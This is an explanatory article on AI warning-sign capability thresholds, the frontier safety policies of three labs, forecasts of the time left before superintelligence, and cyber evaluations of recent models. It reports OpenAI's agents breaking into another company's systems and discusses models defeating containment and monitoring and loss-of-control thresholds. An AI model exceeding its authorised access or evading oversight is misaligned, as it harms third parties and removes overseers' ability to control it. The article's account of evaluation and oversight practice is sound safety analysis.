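# Warning-sign capability thresholds and estimates of the time left before superintelligence

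## What a warning sign is, and what the time is counted to

In AI safety, a warning sign is an observable capability that people take as evidence that a more dangerous or more general capability is near. Examples include finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, and speeding up AI research. A developer or regulator may set a capability threshold, which is a stated level of such an ability at which it treats a system as posing a new risk and requires a response. Crossing a threshold raises the question of how much time remains before superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

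Several warning signs came close together in the autumn of 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI rated its new model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up research (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates of the time left. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the group had gone a little too far, but still put the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at not much under one half (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026).

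### Arrival, date and interval

These announcements are about different things. OpenAI's rating is about whether a capability has arrived, which tests on an existing model can largely settle. A forecast that AI will take over AI research in 2027 is about when the next milestone will come. Tests on present models help with that, but the date also depends on how fast companies add chips and whether present trends hold. Other estimates are of the time between one milestone and a later one, such as automated research and superintelligence. Nobody has observed that interval, so every estimate of it depends on a theory of how research works.

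There is less evidence about the later stages. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, helped build the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts dates and intervals. He trusted its interval forecasts less than its date forecasts, and he expected little new evidence on the interval within a year. He thought disputes about how to model the interval mattered more than measurements of any one quantity in the model.

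These questions are easy to confuse. Anthropic's statement is partly a forecast, though it sounds like a report that a capability has arrived. The company based it on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It is a similar mistake to conclude that superintelligence must be close because a capability has arrived. The time to superintelligence is the time to the next milestone plus the interval after it, and news about a present model may shorten the estimated time to the milestone while leaving the interval as uncertain as before.

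### The ladder of milestones

Forecasters used to ask when "artificial general intelligence" would arrive. Definitions of that term vary so much that the AI Futures Project has largely replaced it with narrower milestones. The table lists the four milestones that matter most here, and transformative AI, an older term that describes effects on the world.

| Milestone | Meaning | What it might look like |
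|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | AI writes, debugs and maintains all the code for a new training run, while people decide whether the run is worth its cost |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Roughly, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | AI reviews a batch of failed experiments and chooses the next one as well as the best scientist in the building |
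| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | One system outdoes a leading tax lawyer at tax law and a leading structural engineer at bridge design |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The world's best mathematician is further behind the AI than an ordinary mathematician is behind the world's best |
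| Transformative AI | AI whose effects on economy and society are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution | Most office work passes from people to machines, much as most labour once left the farm |

The AI Futures Project turned these descriptions into tests for use in a model. An AC, using 5% of the company's computing power, must match the output of all the company's human coders working without AI. A SAR must also have research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Its taste must equal what the company would have if every researcher were as good as its best one, using only 1% of the company's computing power. A TED-AI, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It only has to handle any tenth of those jobs at a time, using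 half of the country's AI computing power.

The test for ASI uses the same jobs and sets a distance above human performance:

ASI − best human = 2 × (best human − median professional)

"Median professional" here means the middle performer if everyone who had taken the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the task. Without a fixed pool like this, the bar would depend on how many people enter each profession. For a version of superintelligence confined to AI research, the project measures the gaps in standard deviations, a common unit of spread in a population. If the best researcher at a company were three standard deviations above the median, the AI would need to be nine above it. No human population contains anyone that far above the median, so the figure extends a human scale well past the point where anyone can check it.

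A person may expect AI to reach some thresholds early and others late. Coding gives quick, clear feedback, whereas TED-AI requires an AI to fix every remaining weakness, including ones that matter little for research, such as difficulty reading a cluttered photograph. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a revision of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, held views close to those of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters. But the commenter expected AC sooner than Lifland did and TED-AI later. If the two had been asked only "when?", either could have appeared to have the earlier forecast, depending on which threshold they had in mind.

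Suppose two analysts agree on the evidence, and both expect AC in the middle of 2028 and ASI five years later. One tells a newspaper "2028" and the other "2033" because they chose different rungs to report. Loose use of "superintelligence" creates the same apparent disagreement. Mowshowitz writes of a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, by which he means AI that can automate AI research or perform all digital tasks. Those descriptions correspond to SAR and TED-AI on the ladder above, and ASI is a further step.

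Some people instead count the time to an event in the world. Mowshowitz lists several, including the first physical effects, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and open takeover by AI. Transformative AI belongs with these because it is defined by its consequences. It could come years after a TED-AI if firms and regulators are slow to absorb the technology, or before it if cheaper, weaker systems change the economy first. Estimating a date for ASI from a date for transformative AI therefore requires a further argument about adoption.

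### Effective compute and the feedback loop

Calendar time is a poor measure of progress up this ladder because companies can spend more in one year than in another. Modellers often use effective compute instead, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains on ten times as many operations, and its new methods need a third as many operations for the same result, its effective compute has risen thirtyfold. The AI Futures Project estimates how much effective compute an AC would require, then projects how fast effective compute will grow to estimate when it will reach that level.

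Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add when counted in doublings. If training compute doubles *c* times a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles *a* times, effective compute doubles *c* + *a* times. For that overall pace to double while training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic efficiency must double 2*a* + *c* times a year, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times its old rate. If the two sources contribute equally at the start, algorithmic progress has to triple. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the factor at about 2.5 to 3. An acceleration that looks modest in overall capability therefore implies a larger one in the research behind it.

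At this point, AI can contribute to its own development. A better model writes code faster and, later, chooses better experiments. This helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, which raises effective compute and makes the next model better still. Eventually, the process could lead to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says that it has not reached that stage and that reaching it is not inevitable.

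In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's argument shows that a loop could exist, but not how fast it would run or whether it would keep going, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. The argument also starts with a machine that is better than humans at everything. In present-day versions, an AI that excels only at AI research could start the process, which is why SAR gets much more attention than its narrow definition might suggest.

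The time left depends heavily on the returns to research. Suppose the factor by which AI speeds up research takes one year to double. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take a little over three years, with most of the gain near the end. If each takes 1.2 times as long, they take about 26 years. The AI Futures Project has used values close to both in successive models. This calculation leaves out growth in computing power, which would shorten the slow case, and any ceiling on intelligence, which would stop growth in the fast case.

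Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from empirical evidence that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The possibility has also moved well into the mainstream of the field. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, describes a white paper whose authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton. In one of its scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks. The white paper also describes such an explosion as far from certain and lists what could prevent it: shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns, and long training runs.

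If the loop did run quickly, it would affect more than AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI that could replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. The length of the interval therefore also determines how long institutions would have to react to these other changes.

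### What a forecast date means

A forecaster who names a single year has usually reduced a whole probability distribution over possible dates, including "never", to one number. Suppose a forecast puts 5% on the years before 2027, 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028 and 12% on 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027, even though the forecast gives an 80% chance that the event doesn't happen that year. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2029, when the cumulative probability rises from 40% to 52%.

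Readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario in the field, often missed this distinction. *AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Seven months after publication, they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians had been somewhat later. For a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than AC, Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The most likely year is a natural choice for a scenario, which has to pick one path. As an estimate of how much time was probably left, however, 2027 was one to three years earlier than these two medians.

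The mode falls before the median because these distributions have a long tail of late dates. The event cannot happen in the past, but it can be delayed almost without limit. An 80% interval, which runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, shows this skew. In December 2025, Lifland's forecast for AC had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. Five years of that interval lie before the median and more than fifty after it. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. A shift of that size matters for planning, but it is small compared with the width of the interval.

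Many dates also assume that companies will keep trying to go faster, but people leave out this condition when they repeat the dates. The trends in chips, staff and algorithms behind these dates come from years when companies were trying to go faster. The AI Futures Project names limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as things that could slow its trend. A political decision to stop is a different kind of event, and past benchmark scores provide almost no evidence of how likely it is. Forecasters also have a practical reason to leave it out. A government deciding whether to intervene needs to know what will happen if it does nothing, and a forecast that already assumed intervention would make the problem look less urgent than it is.

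The condition can change the date by a decade. In *AI 2040*, a later scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Much shorter deliberate delays have already happened. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks in 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An alarming forecast may itself help cause a slowdown. If superintelligence then arrives late, the delay does not show that the forecast was wrong, so anyone scoring the forecast first has to check whether its condition held.

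## Choosing which capabilities to watch

A developer can respond to a warning sign in time only if it has decided beforehand what to look for. The leading AI companies have therefore published safety policies that set thresholds for certain capabilities and describe how the company will respond when a model crosses one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve of these policies. Companies wrote the policies to prevent catastrophes, so a given threshold may be a poor guide to how near superintelligence is.

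### From a feared harm to a written level

Analysts derive a threshold by working backwards from a harm. Suppose they fear that a small group with little training could release a known disease agent. They describe the steps from the group's intention to the release, then ask what the group lacks. If the group can raise the money and buy the equipment but cannot work out why a laboratory procedure has failed, an AI system that supplied that skill would remove the main obstacle. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses this method. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm.

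There are more conceivable harms than any company can test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five conditions for tracking a capability closely:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to the harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could cause the harm in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.
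- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because that capability did not meet these conditions. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully outside classified settings.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that such a policy covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure. The objection has held up fairly well. In 2025, OpenAI put long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, on the research list, with no threshold. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concluded that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Still, a company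 can hardly commit to acting on a capability it cannot detect.

The next step is to define the level, including whom the AI helps and what the help is compared with. OpenAI's lower biological threshold concerns meaningful help to "novices", meaning people with a basic technical background, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for new kinds of weapon if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom the team would have to recruit if it had nothing better than the AI models of 2023. Comparing models with a fixed year lets testers measure the total help. If they compared each model only with the one before it, each might add too little to cross the threshold, however large the total became.

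A single verb can greatly change when a threshold is crossed. OpenAI's lower cyber threshold depends on a model "automating" attacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI could make human attackers far more effective well before it automates their work, and that this would not cross the threshold.

Developers then need tests to judge whether a model meets the written definition of a threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests and chooses in advance the score on each that would indicate a model may have reached the threshold. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from initial idea to release. If the scores are high or the results are unclear, the company can order slower work, such as laboratory studies and attempts by outside experts to draw out the capability. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available.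 Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find better ways to use the same model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can show that a model lacks a capability, but passing them does not prove that the model has it. For example, a model that fails a test of textbook knowledge is unlikely to guide a novice through a laboratory, but one that passes might still be no help there. A committee of OpenAI leaders therefore weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and senior management decides.

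Automated AI research is an exception to this way of testing. A company testing for weapons skills has to worry that attackers will try harder than its testers did. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, so it also counts its own rate of progress as evidence.

### How early the alarm must go off

Safeguards take time to build, so the alarm has to go off before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose that safeguards take six months and that the company tests every three months. In the worst case, its models pass the alarm level the day after a test. Nobody notices for three months, and the safeguards are ready six months after that. The alarm must therefore sit nine months of progress below the dangerous level:

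margin = speed of progress × (time between tests + time to build safeguards)

Converting nine months of warning into a capability level requires a growth rate. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute grows about 5.2-fold in nine months (9 to the power of 0.75). If the danger begins at a certain level of effective compute, the alarm has to be set at about a fifth of that level.

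If progress doubles in speed, so that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, it grows 27-fold in the same nine months. The alarm then has to be set at a twenty-seventh of the dangerous level instead of a fifth. Nine months now bring as much progress as 18 months did before, so the ratio between the dangerous level and the alarm is squared.

If the company leaves the warning threshold where it was, its models will go from that threshold to the dangerous capability in four and a half months instead of nine. Three of those months may pass before the next test, which would leave six weeks to build safeguards that take six months. The dangerous model would then arrive four and a half months before the safeguards were ready. Even with daily tests, the company would have only four and a half months to build them. To finish in time, it would have to build faster, start before its models reached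 the threshold, or slow its own progress.

Anthropic's early policy required a sixfold buffer, close to the 5.2 in the example, and a round of tests every three months. In October 2024 the company dropped the fixed buffer and moved to comprehensive tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements made after a model's main training. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large a buffer should be.

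Both reasons are fair, but testing every six months lengthens the worst case in the example from nine months to twelve, and at the doubled speed the required ratio is 81. Tying tests to effective compute partly offsets this, because the tests come closer together as progress speeds up. A fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months at the ordinary pace and under four at the doubled one. The current policy has neither the six-month rule nor the compute rule. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research.

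Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Read literally, that covers the time between tests, which is three of the nine months in the example, but not the time needed to build safeguards. The company also promises to begin some safeguards early where appropriate, and to test more often or move its alert thresholds if faster progress makes its buffer inadequate. It does not publish the length of the buffer. Outsiders have trouble checking margins at other companies too, since METR found that only nine of the twelve policies state how often testing happens.

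OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best public example of how much time an alarm gives in practice. The company concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, four weeks after its initial conclusion.

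During those weeks, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release since February, but Astra already existed when the warning came, so there was almost no margin below the threshold. OpenAI made up for this by holding back its own work, which a company that felt unable to pause could not have done.

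### What three companies watch

The table compares the current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI uses "High" for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" for those that create a new kind of risk. Google DeepMind has "tracked" levels below some of its critical levels.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
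|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | One threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons, another for replacing the rare experts needed for new ones | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Critical level for helping actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm; tracked level for lesser harm. Also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
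| Cyber | No threshold | High and Critical | One critical level |
| Automated AI research | One threshold, for full replacement of research staff or a doubled pace of progress | High and Critical | Critical levels for acceleration and for full automation |
| Loss of control | Threshold for AI with enough access and autonomy to make catastrophic sabotage plausible | Research list only | Tracked level for stealth and awareness of its own situation |
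| What a crossing requires | Anthropic applies its own planned safeguards and publishes its analysis of the risk. Stricter standards are recommendations for the whole industry | High: tighter security, and in most cases safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Security for the model's files, and an internal review of the remaining risk before release. Critical levels also need a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |

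Newer versions may come soon. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its latest on 2 December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page listed version 3.1 in July. OpenAI's document is the oldest of the three. The company was rewriting it in August, when models were already approaching or reaching its Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI had expected to finish an update before models reached that point. In late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still drafting rules that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Anthropic plans a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace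 Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, which is why the cyber row has a gap. A model as capable as Astra would cross a named threshold at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, so the lack of an announcement from Anthropic is not evidence that its models are worse at hacking. Anthropic's threshold for loss of control depends partly on how people use a model. The company could cross it without training anything new, by giving an existing system more access and relying on it more heavily.

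The policies differ most in what they require after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's is the only one of the three that requires development to halt at a given level of capability. Google DeepMind requires safeguards on use before it releases a model and, for AI research capabilities, also before risky internal use. It does not require them before further development.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

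Anthropic will still delay in certain cases, for instance if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a case applies, so this commitment is unlikely to cause a delay in a close race. The other two policies also allow for what rivals do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI's remain more protective. Google DeepMind can consider similar models with weaker safeguards when it judges how much risk its own release would add.

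Each company relies on its own employees to decide whether a model it wants to release has crossed a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the tracked levels but criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment. Anthropic does require an outside review if a model crosses its AI research threshold and the published risk report omits important information.

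### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union require developers to have thresholds but let them choose the levels. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks.

The EU code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not reached, and allow a safety margin. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next tier.

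These rules also cover smaller disasters than some company policies do. OpenAI's own policy sets its threshold at thousands of deaths, while the legal framework it wrote for California and the EU covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The legal framework also has exploratory tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI's own policy leaves on its research list.

### Signs of harm and signs of superintelligence

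Biological thresholds mainly warn of misuse. A model could cross the lower ones by explaining known laboratory methods clearly, which requires wide knowledge but not the ability to design a better AI system. Crossing one may therefore call for urgent safeguards but barely change a sensible estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is somewhat more informative about timing, because a model that can replace a world-leading specialist can probably do demanding scientific work in at least one field.

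Automated AI research is dangerous mostly because of what it could lead to. Anthropic watches for it because faster research could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is an early warning. It requires tighter security, and OpenAI says that by then it should already have made significant progress on the larger investments that the Critical level will require.

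Google DeepMind's recommendations for guarding its models against theft reflect the same difference. They follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute, on which higher numbers mean stronger protection. The company recommends slightly more than level 2 for models that reach its biological, cyber or manipulation thresholds, level 3 for accelerated AI research, and level 4 for fully automated AI research. It reasons that a thief who stole a model that automates AI research could soon build something much more powerful, given enough computing power. It expects automated defence to limit the damage from the theft of a model that reaches the cyber threshold.

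Cyber capabilities are harder to classify. They are plainly a misuse risk, since criminals and governments already attack computer systems, but some people also treat them as a sign of general progress, because finding and exploiting flaws draws on the same programming skill that AI research needs. The strength of that evidence depends on how far success at hacking carries over to research, which is less well defined.

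Cyber capabilities also matter for loss of control. OpenAI warns that a model able to defeat its containment and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track all the other risks. That is a good reason to react strongly to a cyber warning, regardless of what it implies about when superintelligence might arrive.

### Fire alarms and canaries

Before companies wrote these policies, researchers disagreed about whether useful signs of very powerful AI could exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017) that no such sign could usefully guide action. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room. 75% of people sitting alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

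Yudkowsky argues that people who see smoke already have evidence of a fire. An alarm adds common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no achievement in AI to have this effect, because experts could always explain why the latest one did not count. He also argued that people could not rely on the builders to know when they were close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that human flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who waited for an agreed sign would wait until it was too late.

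Yudkowsky has been largely right that milestones would not produce agreement. AI systems have since passed many that people once proposed as decisive, and informed forecasters still disagree widely about what remains. But he underrated what a company could do by defining its own warning sign. OpenAI described its Critical cyber level in advance, concluded that Astra might have reached it, and delayed training and release.

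That alarm had limits that fit his argument. It bound one company for a few weeks, and that company both wrote the rule and decided when it applied. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April and again in July 2026, which may well have improved the wording. But the company's November declaration that it had met the threshold is a poor source of common knowledge, because it rested partly on expectations, which outsiders cannot check as they can a test result.

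Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, took the opposite view in "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization" (2020). He proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. His examples included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and AI that could formulate its own learning problems, which people then did almost entirely by hand. He expected that once AI reached one of these milestones, there would still be ample time to prepare before human-level AI arrived.

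Some of his canaries have proved much more useful than others. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eight months after the essay, and few people took it as a sign that human-level AI was near. Reliable driving depends heavily on sensors, safety engineering and permits, so its timing is weak evidence about AI research. The medical canary is ambiguous because language models were passing written medical examinations by 2023, but an examination covers only part of a doctor's job.

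Formulating learning problems was the better choice, because companies now watch for it as part of automated AI research. It is also the canary least likely to leave the ample time Etzioni promised. A sign closer to the process that could produce superintelligence is better evidence of when superintelligence would arrive, but it is likely to give less warning.

In "Artificial Canaries" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a systematic way to choose canaries. They suggested asking experts which capabilities a target would require and which of those depend on others, then drawing a map with arrows from each capability to those that depend on it. A capability with many outgoing arrows makes a good canary, because progress there could unlock many others. Suppose long projects, personal assistance and scientific work all require reliable memory. Memory would then be worth watching,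 unlike skill at chess, which nothing else on the map requires. Their own map, for AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks, suggested flexible memory and symbol-like representations as canaries.

Those two canaries have not been much use, because developers improved many abilities together by training larger models on more data, and nobody can say exactly when a model acquired flexible memory. A map of this kind also depends on its experts' theory of intelligence, and they may believe an ingredient is indispensable when engineers could find a way around it.

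The method works better for a narrower target with steps that people can test. For automated AI research, a map of the steps would include writing code, keeping a long experiment running, noticing that a result is wrong, and choosing what to try next. Companies can measure coding fairly well, but the judgment needed to choose what to try next, often called research taste, is much harder to test, and more of the later steps depend on it.

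## Judging whether the cyber threshold has been crossed

Hacking skill is much easier to test than research taste. An exploit is a working method of turning a software flaw into unauthorised control or access, and a tester can run one to see whether it works. A company can therefore judge a cyber threshold mostly from what a model does in tests, though the wording still leaves room for argument. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

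- Without human intervention, the model can find zero-day vulnerabilities and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems in real use.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can plan a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. A hardened system has extra layers of defence, so one flaw is rarely enough to take it over.

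### From a flaw to control of a computer

Suppose a researcher discovers that a browser mishandles a certain kind of web page. The researcher first shows that the flaw is real by building a proof of concept, an input that reliably makes the browser misbehave, often by crashing it. An exploit must go further and make the browser run the attacker's instructions. The attacker is then still inside the sandbox, a walled-off area that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. Getting out usually takes a second flaw, and full control of the machine may take a third. Security researchers call a series of exploits combined in this way an exploit chain.

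Each stage requires a different skill. Finding a flaw requires noticing a wrong assumption in a large body of code. Building an exploit requires a detailed understanding of how the program uses memory, and a way past defences designed to make such flaws useless. In a chain, every part has to work in turn, often on the first attempt.

Until 2026, AI models were much better at the first stage than at the later ones. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how far they got. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and divides the path from flaw to control into 16 steps that a program can check.

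Every model could at least trigger the flaws. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress inside V8's sandbox, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to run code of its own choosing. The next best entry did this with two flaws, with the help of proprietary tools.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its own tests of Mythos Preview in April 2026, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed a program and its source code in a container without internet access, and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those most likely to contain flaws, and a final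 copy discarded reports of trivial problems.

One test compared how well Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 build exploits. It used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 and that Mozilla fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

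This test covered only the middle stage of an attack, since the flaws were already known and the target was the JavaScript engine rather than a whole browser. A whole browser also has a sandbox, and when Claude first produced Firefox exploits earlier in the year, Anthropic noted that they worked only in a test environment without it.

A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program takes in data. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst failure each run caused on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level three once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten separate, fully patched targets. That is a low rate, but each target got only one run, and an attacker may need only one success.

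Mythos Preview also found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major browser when users directed it to. One browser exploit combined four flaws and escaped two layers of sandboxing. The model also found a flaw in software that cloud providers use to keep their customers' systems apart, but could not build a working exploit from it.

These results appear to come close to meeting OpenAI's first condition for Critical, and they came five months before OpenAI gave any model that rating. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so it had no equivalent rating to give. It offered Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic stated in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that this decision did not come from its scaling policy.

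Anthropic was acting on its own judgment of the danger. Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to secure the most important software before similar models became widely available. Cheng and colleagues were most worried by the model's ability to assemble complete attack chains. The decision was probably sensible, but it gave outsiders no rule for predicting what Anthropic would do with its next model.

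### OpenAI's rating of Astra

OpenAI rated Astra Critical using both benchmarks and supervised attacks on real software. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the benchmark's vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this test, Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also found two zero-day vulnerabilities during the test and used them in its exploits.

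OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on several other tests. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two tests in the table.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break components like those in OpenAI's internal systems, nearly all through zero-day vulnerabilities | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
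| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack scenarios, at least once each | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The supervised attacks are the closest match to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. This was a deliberate change from normal practice, in which a human researcher points the AI to a promising area and redirects it when it reaches a dead end.

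After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain that escaped a widely used browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the chain to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

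Irregular's findings were more mixed. Astra's successes on FrontierCyber included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

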